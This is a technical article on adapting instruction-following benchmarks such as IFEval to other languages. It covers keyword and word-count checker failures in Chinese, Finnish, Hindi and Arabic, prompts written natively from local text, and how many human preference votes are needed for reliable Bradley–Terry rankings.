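The letter-frequency checker accepts only the letters a to z. If a builder enters anything else, such as "ñ" or a Hindi letter, the published code replaces it with a random English letter without warning, so the checker counts a different letter from the one in the prompt. A Spanish response will often pass anyway because it contains plenty of common letters, but a Hindi response will almost always fail a check for a minimum count.

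### Required and forbidden words

IFEval checks for required and forbidden words differently. A required word can appear anywhere, even inside another word, so "category" satisfies a request for "cat". A forbidden word counts only if it has a word boundary on both sides, meaning a point where a letter meets a non-letter. The boundary rule makes sense in English, where a ban on "cat" shouldn't rule out "category". The table shows what the two checks do in other languages.

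| Text in the response | Word in the checker | Does the required-word check find it? | Does the forbidden-word check find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I live in a city | city | yes | yes |
| 我們去公園散步 ("we're going for a walk in the park") | 公園 (park) | yes | no |
| asun talossa (Finnish: "I live in a house") | talo (house) | yes | no |
| asun kaupungissa (Finnish: "I live in a city") | kaupunki (city) | no | no |
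| ठंडा पानी चाहिए (Hindi: "I want cold water") | पानी (water) | yes | no |

Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the forbidden-word check, which looks for word boundaries, would find 公園 ("park") only between punctuation marks or spaces. In Finnish, the ending that means "in" attaches to the noun, so the check misses "talo" ("house") in "talossa". "Kaupunki" ("city") also changes its second k to a g before this ending, so neither the forbidden-word check nor the required-word check finds it in "kaupungissa". A response containing only that form would fail an instruction to use "kaupunki" and pass an instruction to avoid it.

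The check misses the Hindi word, which isn't inflected, because it ends in a vowel sign. Python doesn't treat vowel signs as letters, so it finds no word boundary between the sign and the following space. Unless someone changes the code, a ban on any of the many Hindi words that end in a vowel sign is practically unenforceable.

Words that look identical can also differ in their encoding. The Yoruba letter ọ may be a single character or an "o" followed by a separate dot, and a plain search won't match the two. Converting the keyword and the response to the same Unicode form before the search fixes this without making the test easier or harder.

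### Are models really better at avoiding words?

Jayakumar and colleagues found that models from every family they tested were good at avoiding keywords in Indic languages and much worse at including them. They suggest that models understand a word well enough to suppress it but have trouble producing the exact form required.

Judging from IFEval's code, checker errors could explain part of this difference, though the team does not report this. The team describes new code for counting words and sentences but mentions no change to the keyword checks. If they kept IFEval's forbidden-word check, it would have passed many responses that contained the banned word. Inflection would have widened the difference further, because the checks miss inflected forms of both required and forbidden words. For example, the Hindi word for "boy" is लड़का in the dictionary but often लड़के in a sentence.

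But checker errors probably don't explain all of it. Most words are absent from most responses, so avoiding one is easy. The same pattern appears in CAPITU, the Brazilian Portuguese benchmark by Bonás and colleagues, where models averaged 99.1% on prohibitions and 91.6% on instructions about words. A manual audit of CAPITU's checkers found no response that had wrongly passed. The comparison is imperfect because the 91.6% includes harder instructions, such as a limit on how often any word may be repeated.

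Anyone with the Indic responses could check this inference without running a model again, by repeating the forbidden-word check with a proper definition of a letter and counting the passes that become failures. If the inference is right, most of the new failures should involve words that end in a vowel sign.

### Repairs and what they cost

A segmenter, a program that divides text into words, allows benchmarks to keep word limits in Chinese or Thai. But segmenters can divide the same text differently, so a response may pass with one and fail with another. The builder should name the version used and prefer ranges to exact counts. Even a perfect segmenter wouldn't make word counts comparable across languages. The Finnish word "talossanikin" means "in my house too", so 300 words of Finnish can hold much more than 300 words of English.

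For Chinese, it's more natural to count characters, because Chinese speakers usually set lengths that way. The number in the prompt then has to change too. At the rate of the park sentence, 300 characters are only about 185 words, so translating "300 words" as "300 characters" shortens the task by more than a third. Any conversion rate is approximate and varies with the style of the text.

For inflected languages, a lemmatizer can reduce each word to its dictionary form before the keyword search, so that "kaupungissa" counts as "kaupunki". Many low-resource languages have no good lemmatizer, because building one usually takes labelled data. A speaker can instead list the acceptable forms of each keyword, which is feasible for a few hundred keywords. Either method is more lenient than the original English check, in which "cities" doesn't count as "city". For a fair comparison, the builder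 should rescore the English responses under the same rule.

Removing the word boundaries would fix the Chinese forbidden-word check in most cases. It would also create some false alarms, because 發展中國家 ("developing countries") contains 中國 ("China").

Jayakumar and colleagues adapted the instructions about capital letters by asking for a response in English. Models scored 28 percentage points lower on these instructions when prompted in Hindi rather than English, a much larger gap than the 11 to 16 points on the other types. Some models answered in the language of the prompt, and others answered in English but ignored the instruction about capitals.

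The remaining option is to drop the instruction type. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) did this in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, which tests whether models obey the more authoritative of two conflicting instructions, such as a developer's over a user's, in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. In the part of their benchmark taken from IFEval, they removed instructions tied to English words, letter case or the alphabet. They kept 11 types and changed the checking code to accept each language's own commas and quotation marks.

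Filtering the set to 11 instruction types makes the six languages easier to compare, but changes what the test measures. Nine of the types concern layout, such as JSON, bullet points, titles and placeholders. The other two concern sentence counts and commas, and none concerns word choice. Jayakumar and colleagues found that models handle formatting well and struggle with keywords, so models will probably score higher on the filtered set than on the full one. Scores on the filtered set also can't be compared with published IFEval scores.

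Moon and colleagues' main measure is partly protected from the remaining checker errors because it divides a model's score with a conflicting instruction by its score without one. If a checker wrongly fails the same share of good responses in both conditions, the ratio doesn't change. The same errors would lower the raw score that an ordinary benchmark reports.

### Instructions that belong to one language

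Dussolle and colleagues chose French, Japanese and Spanish for M-IFEval because their team had a native speaker of each. Each speaker removed the IFEval instructions that didn't fit and added others that a native speaker could follow easily. The Japanese version omits IFEval's word limits and its instructions about letter case.

The Spanish additions cover the letters ñ and ü, accents, and the opening question and exclamation marks (¿ and ¡). The French additions include adding accents to a text, avoiding œ and ç, and addressing the reader informally. One Japanese instruction forbids katakana, the script used mainly for foreign loanwords, so a writer has to plan ahead to use native words or spell loanwords in another script.

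The speakers wrote a checker for each instruction, had a language model draft prompts, and then selected and edited the drafts. The finished set has 115 prompts in Spanish, 172 in Japanese and 235 in French. The table gives strict scores for four of the eight models tested. "Own" is the score on only the language-specific instructions.

| Model | English IFEval | Spanish: all | Spanish: own | French: all | French: own | Japanese: all | Japanese: own |
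|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 75.0 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 75.7 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 87.8 | 80.4 | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.0 | 82.5 | 54.2 | 81.7 | 78.4 | 65.9 | 54.5 |

GPT-4o had the best English score but came fifth on average in the other three languages. In Japanese, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the instructions taken from IFEval (84.8% to 81.2%) but worse on those specific to Japanese. A team choosing a model for Japanese users by its English score or by a translated test could therefore choose the wrong one.

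These comparisons are based on few examples, however. All the Spanish-only scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that there were 24 such instructions, each worth about four points. The Japanese-only scores are consistent with a total of 88, in which case Sonnet would have followed eight more instructions than o1.

The ten instruction types with the lowest scores were all specific to one language. When told to avoid katakana, models did so only 14.3% of the time. They averaged 0.0% on instructions about how often to use ñ, such as using it exactly five times. Dussolle and colleagues contrast this with high English scores on instructions such as using the letter c at least 60 times, but an exact count is harder to meet than a minimum. They suspect that the difficulty comes from tokens, which usually contain several characters.

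A score of zero can also come from a faulty checker. Eight models each answered at least four prompts for this instruction, and all of the 32 or more responses failed, including those from o1, which reasons before it answers. The team shows examples of failed responses, so the failures may well be real. Running the checker on a sentence written by hand with exactly five ñ's would show whether it can pass any response.

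### Vowel marks in Arabic and characters in Chinese

Arabic IFEval includes instructions about diacritics and morphology, which also interfere with ordinary checks. Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels. If a response includes them, a search for كتاب ("book") doesn't find كِتاب, the same word with one vowel marked. IFEval's word counter splits a word at every mark, so كَتَبَ ("he wrote") counts as three words. If a prompt asks for full vowel marks and at most 100 words, a response could fail the word limit because it includes the marks.

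One remedy is to strip the marks before counting words or searching for keywords, and keep them only for instructions about the marks. Attached prefixes and irregular plurals need separate treatment. If the forbidden word is كتاب ("book"), a whole-word search misses الكتاب ("the book"), and even a substring search misses the plural, كتب.

Dialects add more variation. A sample chat in *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, gives كيف حالك as the standard way to ask "How are you?" and إزيك as the Egyptian way. A checker that requires the standard phrase would fail a natural Egyptian response. The builder has to decide whether the instruction requires that exact phrase or only its meaning, and word the prompt accordingly.

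The rules in *MM-IFEval-Pro* are a good template for Chinese. The benchmark tests models that read both images and text, but its text checkers would work without the images. It labels each type of instruction as suitable for Chinese, English or both, and its prompt generator uses only types that suit the language of the response, so a Chinese prompt never includes an instruction about title case.

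Length limits are measured in space-separated words for English and in characters for Chinese, where a run of digits counts as one character. "2026年" ("the year 2026") therefore has a length of two rather than five. Sentence counts use separate punctuation rules for each language.

With these checkers, Qwen3-VL-8B met 79.0% of the requirements in Chinese and 78.6% in English, and InternVL3.5-8B met 66.3% and 63.9%. The prompts and some of the instruction types differ between the two languages, so these scores don't establish that the models follow instructions equally well in both. But the Chinese scores don't have the sharp drop that an English word counter would cause on Chinese text.

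### Word endings in Portuguese

CAPITU has 59 types of instruction, more than twice as many as IFEval. Its prompts ask for reviews, letters and other texts about eight Brazilian novels. A program built 200 single prompts and 100 three-turn conversations from templates, without using a language model. Some instructions concern word endings, such as "-mente", which forms adverbs, and "-ando", "-endo" and "-indo", which form gerunds. Others require connecting words from a fixed list or forbid first-person pronouns.

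The wording of the instructions about endings matches what the checker tests, which avoids a common source of error. The prompt specifies words ending in "-inho" rather than diminutives, so "vinho" (wine) counts although it isn't a diminutive. Similarly, "quando" (when) counts towards a limit on words ending in "-ando". This tests less grammar than an instruction about real diminutives would. Bonás and colleagues also left out requests such as using a formal register, because no word list could determine whether a response met them.

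The best of the 18 models, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, followed every instruction in 98.5% of the single prompts. Sabiazinho-4, a Portuguese model from Maritaca AI, where most of the benchmark's authors work, scored 87.0%, one point (two prompts) above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On average, the models followed requests for words ending in "-inho" or "-inha" 67.8% of the time and limits on gerunds 79.7% of the time. In one review, a Qwen model used eight gerunds where the prompt allowed four, perhaps because gerunds are common in Portuguese literary criticism. Writing an exact number of words, which isn't specific to Portuguese, was the hardest instruction, and models followed it only 21.1% of the time.

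### Testing the checkers

To check how reliable these scores were, Bonás and colleagues had a person judge 100 responses without seeing the checker's results. The checker had passed 53 and failed 47. The person agreed with all the passes but overturned eight of the 47 failures (17%).

Five of the eight cases involved bulleted lists, where the checker required a minimum number of items that the prompt never mentioned. In another two, the checker mistook "nos" for a first-person pronoun. The word can mean "us", but it is also a contraction of "em" and "os", meaning "in the". In the last case, the checker's fixed list of connecting words was missing one.

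Bonás and colleagues estimate that fixing these faults would raise most models' scores by one or two points. They also treat the published scores as lower limits, because all 53 passes were correct. That is a little too confident, since this result is still compatible with an error rate of about 5%.

The audit also missed a problem in one of the paper's examples. The prompt asks for exactly eight lines whose first letters spell "CÉU" (sky), which is impossible if read literally because the word has only three letters. Some models scored 100% on structural instructions, so the checker presumably ignores the extra lines.

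*MM-IFEval-Pro* automatically filters out impossible combinations. A model answers each new prompt, and the prompt stays in the set only if that answer passes every check. This also removes some prompts that are possible but too hard for the model. It doesn't catch a checker that passes every answer, like the forbidden-word check in Chinese.

A builder can catch both kinds of error by giving each checker one response that should pass and one that should fail. IFEval's code includes a file of such examples, *instructions test*, whose only case for the response-language check is the sentence "The response is English". For another language, a native speaker could write about 50 short responses to cover all 25 instruction types. These should include awkward cases, such as a forbidden word in the middle of a Chinese sentence, a Finnish keyword with an ending, or a Hindi word that ends in a vowel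 sign.

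## Writing new prompts from local text and local authors

A translated prompt can be grammatical and have a sound checker but still contain a request for something no local user would want. Jayakumar and colleagues found that keyword and length instructions were the most likely to have this problem. The required keywords suited an English prompt, but their translations had no particular connection with how people write about the topic in Tamil or Odia. Instructions to start a response with a given word were often ungrammatical because Indic languages order words differently from English. For example, a Hindi statement normally ends with its verb, so opening with the Hindi for "went" produces a strange sentence.

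Translated questions also keep their American topics unless someone changes them. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, identifies this problem in a set of science questions written for American schoolchildren. Even a perfect translation leaves questions that an Icelandic teacher would hesitate to give a class without adapting them.

The alternative is to write the prompts in the target language from the start. The writer can be a paid annotator, a volunteer or a language model working from local text.

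### Starting from text that already meets the constraint

Jayakumar and colleagues used a language model to build IndicIFEval-Ground, the second part of their benchmark. This part covers the six types of constraint that had caused the most trouble in translation: including a keyword, avoiding a keyword, using a keyword a set number of times, starting with a given word, writing a set number of sentences, and writing a set number of paragraphs. They first found a text that met a constraint, then produced a prompt to which that text could have been a response.

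The keywords come from Sangraha, a corpus of text in Indian languages. The team ranked words by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which is high for a word that is common in one document and rare in the others. The usual formula is

TF-IDF = (occurrences in the document) × ln(number of documents / number of documents containing the word).

In a corpus of 100,000 documents, a word that occurs four times in one article and appears in only 100 documents scores 4 × ln(1,000), or about 27.6. The word for "and" may occur 30 times in the same article, but it appears in every document, so it scores 30 × ln(1), which is zero. The team kept about 30 high-scoring words per language.

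A program then searched the corpus for passages that already met a constraint, such as containing a keyword exactly four times, and found roughly 300 to 500 per language. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each passage and its constraint, along with one of 16 tasks, such as writing a poem, an email or a news article. One resulting Assamese prompt was for a short report on a 36-hour hunger strike against India's Citizenship (Amendment) Act, using the keyword নাগৰিকত্ব ("citizenship") exactly four times. The source passage also uses the word exactly four times, so the builder knows that ordinary Assamese can meet the constraint.

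The method also makes some instructions about a response's first word natural. For example, a Malayalam prompt asks for a newspaper feature that begins with "കോഴിക്കോട്:" ("Kozhikode:"), as a news story opens with a city's name.

Finally, one native speaker per language judged whether each prompt was meaningful, whether it stated the constraint clearly, and whether anyone could answer it without seeing the passage. Reviewers could only accept or reject prompts. They accepted 5,171 of 6,137 (84%), from 59% in Assamese to 99% in Punjabi, which left between 257 and 457 prompts per language. The 16% rejection rate is about five times the rate for the translated prompts. In Malayalam, the reviewer accepted all 490 translations, but 96 of the 446 new prompts failed. If the same person checked both parts, the perfect acceptance rate for translations was probably not simply due to leniency.

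Some contrived prompts got through anyway. In one Kannada prompt, the model must write a conversation in which an official tells a citizen not to use the word "building" in official communication, but the answer can't contain the word "building". This seems to have happened because the team told Gemini to make each constraint feel purposeful.

### A different ranking of models

The table shows prompt-level accuracy under loose scoring, averaged over the 14 languages, for seven of the 19 models tested on both parts.

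| Model | Translated prompts | Prompts from local text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.3 | 52.7 |

Jayakumar and colleagues warn against comparing scores directly between the two columns because the prompts differ in topic, structure and difficulty, so Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 90.0 to 62.6 doesn't show that local prompts are harder. Comparing the models' rankings in each column is fairer, and the rankings differ a lot. Gemini 3 Pro drops from first place to eighth, behind Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. In Hindi and Gujarati it scores below even Llama 3.2 1B, and it is hard to believe that this reflects how well the two models follow instructions.

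The weak models rise partly because most of the new prompts test one instruction, while a translated prompt can contain up to three. The fall of the strong models is harder to explain. They may write longer answers, and a long report on a protest against a citizenship law will naturally use "citizenship" more than four times. TF-IDF would make this worse because it selects words that are central to the topic. Or the checkers may be faulty. Scores for each constraint type would help separate these explanations, and I wouldn't choose a model by this ranking until someone has examined those scores.

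### Prompts by paid annotators

*Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025) describes IFEval-Hi, a set of 848 prompts that five annotators, all NVIDIA employees, wrote from scratch over ten weeks. The set keeps 22 of IFEval's instruction types and drops those that don't suit Hindi, such as changing letter case. Each assignment paired one to three instruction types with an Indian theme from Wikipedia's categories, such as festivals, philosophy or the economy. One annotator wrote a prompt for a letter to a friend explaining the government's "Make in India" campaign in at least 200 words, with no commas and at least three uses of the word "भारत" ("India").

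The annotators recorded the checker's settings as they wrote each prompt, so nobody had to match a translated keyword to a translated sentence afterwards. They began with prompts containing one instruction and moved on to prompts with two or three. Developers reviewed about half of the new prompts every week and returned the faulty ones with comments.

Kamath and colleagues don't report a cost, but their description allows a rough estimate of the time. The five annotators worked two to three hours a day. If they all worked five days a week, the set took 500 to 750 hours, or 35 to 53 minutes per prompt, not counting the developers' reviews.

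Cost estimates for benchmarks usually assume far less work than this. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) estimates that the benchmarks it surveyed cost more than $11 million, assuming ten cents per example. At that price, IFEval-Hi would have cost $85, or at most 17 cents per hour of work. Ten cents may be about right for labelling a tweet as positive or negative, but a team planning to write prompts would do better to budget by the hour.

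For MT-Bench-Hi, a Hindi version of MT-Bench with 200 questions, the same team paid annotators to write new questions only in the categories where it expected culture to matter, which were writing, roleplay, humanities and information extraction. For mathematics, coding, reasoning and science, the team machine-translated the English questions and had people check the translations. This is a sensible division for a small budget, since a task like writing a sorting algorithm doesn't depend on local culture.

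A score on new prompts is still relative to the benchmark used. Llama 3.1 8B scores 48.8% on IFEval-Hi, 53.6% on the translated Hindi prompts of Jayakumar and colleagues, and 65.2% on their Hindi prompts from local text. The scoring variants may differ, but a user who saw only one of these figures could be quite wrong about the model's Hindi.

### Prompts by volunteers

A project without a budget for annotators can ask speakers to contribute. The largest such effort is Aya, which Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aya Dataset*. The project attracted 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. About 139,000 are original, and the rest are edited versions of existing pairs. Contributors asked about things they knew, such as the Igbo new yam festival or the number of nests in a historic pigeon tower in Meybod, Iran.

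Most of this is training data. The test portion includes 250 open-ended, human-written prompts in each of seven languages. These prompts have no checkers.

The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote everything. One volunteer wrote all the Zulu data and another all the Sindhi, so a dataset can be entirely native and still reflect one person's interests. The amount of data ranged from 79 pairs in Kurdish to 14,597 in Malagasy. Volunteers were active for five days on average, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

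Quality control also takes more work when anyone can join. One contributor submitted 3,684 items. Many of these had no instruction and simply paired an extract from a text with its continuation as the "answer". Singh and colleagues had contributors rate and edit one another's work, which helps only if a language has more than one contributor.

### Topic, facts and manners

A prompt's cultural fit has at least three parts: whether the topic is familiar, whether the answer gets local facts right, and whether local readers would consider the answer good and polite. The Diwali prompt that Zeng and colleagues adapted from a Thanksgiving one shows how these parts differ. It asks for a story about a child celebrating Diwali with the family, lighting lamps and sharing sweets.

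Replacing Thanksgiving with Diwali makes the prompt's topic suit an Indian user, but it fixes only the topic. Suppose a model answers in Hindi with a story set in spring, in which the child throws coloured powder at her cousins and calls her grandfather "तू". Diwali falls in October or November, and the coloured powder belongs to Holi, another festival. "तू" is the least formal of the three Hindi words for "you", and many families would find it rude from a grandchild. If the prompt required the word "diya" three times and no more than 300 words, a checker could still give this story full marks.

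Familiarity of topic, factual accuracy and manners each need a different kind of test. A local author can choose a familiar topic when writing the prompt. Checking facts requires a reference answer or a well-informed reader. Judging manners requires several readers, because people of different ages and regions disagree about what is polite.

IndicIFEval-Ground and IFEval-Hi therefore test how well models follow instructions on Indian topics, but not whether their answers are accurate about India or written in Hindi that people like. MT-Bench-Hi could in principle catch the mistakes in the Diwali story because a language model judges the whole answer, but Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may miss nuances in Hindi.

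### Do native tests predict what local users prefer?

The main argument for paying local authors is that their tests should agree better with local users. The most-cited evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who ranked 30 models by their scores on various benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's votes. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for five tests in Chinese:

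| Test | Origin | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | translated from English | 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | translated from English | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | written in Chinese | 0.68 |
| GlobalMMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | translated by people | 0.49 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | machine-translated | 0.47 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the Chinese exam questions agreed with the votes better than the translated ones did, 0.68 against 0.47 and 0.49. But this is one native test in one language, and with 30 models, a rough 95% interval around 0.68 runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. The two translated tests at the top of the table also weaken the case for native questions. One of them, ARC, consists of American school science questions, the kind of material that *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* objects to in Icelandic, yet it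 agreed with the votes better than the Chinese exams did. The skill a test measures seems to matter at least as much as where its questions come from.

A Korean comparison found the same pattern as the Chinese one, but with a smaller difference. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports that KMMLU, a native Korean exam set, had a correlation of 0.94 with a human ranking of models, compared with 0.86 for a translated MMLU. A team using either one to choose between models would rarely pick the worse model.

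*Gold vs. Translation* criticizes such comparisons because strong models do well on almost any test, so two tests can agree without measuring the same thing. The paper compares translated MMLU with native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, using 29 models, and checks whether the translated score helps predict the native one after accounting for each model's size and reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons, the evidence was fragile in two, and the translated score added nothing significant in one.

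Translated tests agreed best with Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, putting about 94% of model pairs in the same order. They agreed least with questions about Swedish people and events, at about 75%. Those were also the only questions that weren't multiple choice, so the format may partly explain the lower agreement. A Norwegian quiz largely about Norwegian culture agreed well with translated MMLU, so local content alone doesn't necessarily lower agreement. However, the paper compares tests only with other tests and includes no data from users.

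Scores on natively written questions can also fail to match users' preferences. INCLUDE is a collection of exam questions from many countries in their original languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering score much higher on INCLUDE than versions of the same models that don't, but often do no better in users' votes. INCLUDE scores also correlate closely with scores on an English knowledge test (ρ = 0.83). The reported significance level is consistent with a comparison of only six models, so these results are a reason for caution but not a precise estimate.

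These studies support using native tests to measure local knowledge, but they give only weak support to the general claim that native tests match users' preferences better. They also cover exams and mathematics, not instruction following. Someone with a few thousand votes from Hindi speakers could test the claim for instruction following by checking whether the translated or the locally grounded prompts of Jayakumar and colleagues produce a model ranking closer to the voters'. The two rankings differ too much for both to be right. The ranking from the translated prompts would probably be closer, because few Hindi speakers are likely to prefer Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 3 Pro.

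### The habits of whoever writes the prompts

A test written by a model may be biased towards that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and then had all three translate every text into English. Each model ranked itself first on average when it graded the translations of texts it had written.

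Self-grading explains only part of this advantage. When each model graded the translations itself, it ranked 0.26 to 0.55 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When an independent program graded them, each model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to repetitive writing. In languages a model handles poorly, it reuses a few patterns, which it translates more easily than other models do. About 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Keeping only the 50 most varied texts from each model reduced the advantage. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that benchmarks generated by a model can favour that model.

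The effect depends on the language, but less consistently than Xu and colleagues suggest. They repeated the experiment with chat prompts and describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 places in each of English, Korean and Bemba.

IndicIFEval-Ground shows no obvious sign of this bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts, yet the newer Gemini models did worse on them than GPT-5. The design offers some protection because a program scores the responses and a human-written passage supplies the topic and the keyword. But the prompts still seem to carry Gemini's style, as in the Kannada conversation about the unmentionable building. A builder can reduce the risk by using two or three models to write prompts, discarding prompts that resemble one another, and checking whether each model does unusually well on its own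 prompts.

The way a writing task is set up can also influence what human authors write. The annotators for MT-Bench-Hi saw an English question, a model's answer and a judge's rating before writing their own questions, which probably kept their questions close to the English one. In Aya, answers became noticeably longer after the organizers introduced a quality score and encouraged contributors to expand short ones.

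The practical choice of author depends on what the language lacks. The passage search needs a large and varied corpus, which Hindi and Taiwan's Traditional Chinese both have. For a language with as little text as Nuer, a builder would do better to pay a few speakers to write prompts. Either way, the prompts will have no counterparts in other languages, so a team that also wants to compare its scores with English should include a translated part, as Jayakumar and colleagues did.

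## Collecting human preference votes with few speakers

A program can check that a Hindi letter uses "भारत" three times, but a human reader has to judge whether the letter is good enough to send. Even a team that hopes to use a model as a judge first needs some human readers to validate it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of published studies, warns that model judges often lack adequate human validation in low-resource languages.

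### From prompts to votes

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma et al., 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada prompt is about why film actors don't become prominent in Karnataka's politics the way they do in neighbouring states. Between 12 and 20 models answered the prompts in each language, with answers limited to 300 words so that people could read them on a phone.

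Paid native speakers then compared every pair of models on every prompt. They saw the two answers without the models' names, chose the better one or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged each of the 21,690 pairs, and the majority verdict was final. If all three disagreed, the pair counted as a tie.

To test consistency, Watts and colleagues showed 10% of the pairs a second time with the answers swapped. In the pilot, they had repeated every pair, which doubled the work. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, so the position of an answer made little difference.

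Any two raters gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Fleiss's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The average kappa was 0.54, which implies chance agreement of about 35%, close to the 33% expected with three options. Kappa was 0.57 on health and finance prompts and 0.50 on cultural prompts. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the humans slightly less than they agreed with one another.

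GPT-4o came first in most languages, followed by Llama 3 70B. Small models fine-tuned on Indian-language data beat the open models they started from, but not GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The raters slightly favoured longer answers. When both answers contained invented facts, the raters still picked a winner 53% of the time, so a high rank doesn't mean a model is accurate.

### From votes to a ranking

The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models, except that each chat model has one strength, s, for all its responses:

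P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A wins 55% of the votes against B, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Leaderboards usually multiply strengths by 400/ln(10), about 174, to match the Elo scale used in chess, which makes the gap 35 points. The Elo formula printed in *PARIKSHA* reverses the two ratings, so copying it gives the weaker model the better odds.

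A program fits the ranking by finding the scores that make the observed votes most likely, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the differences between scores matter, so the builder fixes one model's score, as Watts and colleagues did by setting Llama 2 7B at 800. The fit also allows comparisons between models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the scores imply that A will beat C about 65% of the time.

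Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, originally updated its Elo ratings after every vote, as in chess. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, announced a switch to Bradley–Terry because it gave much more stable ratings. Chess ratings count recent games more heavily because players improve, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter.

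The fit can also correct for some of the voters' biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, so the site added a term to the formula to correct for this. A small project can do the same, or show each model equally often on each side.

### How many votes it takes

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting that model A wins 55% of votes and not 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of votes it needs is

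n ≈ [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780.

The number falls quickly as the gap between the models grows:

| True win rate | Difference in strength | Elo points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 | 47 |

These are decisive votes. If a quarter of all votes are ties, the team has to collect 1,040 to get 780 decisive ones.

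The votes also have to be independent, which is the hardest condition to meet when a language has few speakers. A person who likes short, formal answers will keep voting for the model that writes them. If each person casts m votes, and the correlation between one person's votes is ρ, then n votes are worth only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 780 votes from ten people are worth about as much as 90 votes from 90 different people. More votes from the same ten people would never raise that equivalent above 100.

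Votes on the same pair of answers are also correlated. If we take PARIKSHA's kappa as a rough measure of that correlation, three people's votes on one pair give about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. A team that mainly wants a ranking could have several people judge a fifth of the pairs, which is enough to estimate agreement, and use the other votes on new prompts.

Comparing more models takes more votes. Ten models form 45 pairs, so collecting 780 votes for each pair would take 35,100 votes. A Bradley–Terry model needs far fewer because it also uses A's results against C and D to estimate A's strength relative to B. If k models have similar strength and each pair is compared equally often, separating any given two that are 35 points apart takes about 780 × (k − 1) votes in total, or 7,020 for ten models.

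Even French, a language with plenty of voters, can have too few votes. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the French ranking of 15 December 2025 had 51,497 votes for 176 models, or about three per pair, but needed about 136,500 by the formula above. The leading model scored 1518 ± 33 from 377 votes. Arena uses the confidence intervals to calculate each model's possible ranks, which ran from 1st to 23rd for the leading model and from 1st to 50th for the fifth. The overall ranking is much more precise. Arena (2026) had 6.8 million votes across all languages by June, and gives an interval of only ±3 for a model with 84,375 votes.

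### Getting by with fewer votes

The simplest way to reduce the number of votes needed is to test fewer models. By the same formula, cutting the number of models from 20 to five reduces the total from 14,820 votes to 3,120. The smaller test can identify the best model only if it is among those five. If the team picks them with an automatic test, a faulty checker can remove a good model before any speaker sees its responses.

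Adaptive pairing saves votes by sending each new voter to the pair of models whose order is least certain. In PARIKSHA's Bengali ranking, GPT-4o scored 1551 and Llama 2 7B scored 800, so GPT-4o should win about 99% of the time. PARIKSHA compared these two as many times as it compared Llama 3 70B with Gemini Pro 1.0, which tied at 1444. A vote on the first pair carries about a twentieth of the information of a vote on the second. But early votes decide where later ones go, so adaptive pairing assumes that the first voters resemble the rest. It also assumes that a single score describes a model's strength on every kind of prompt.

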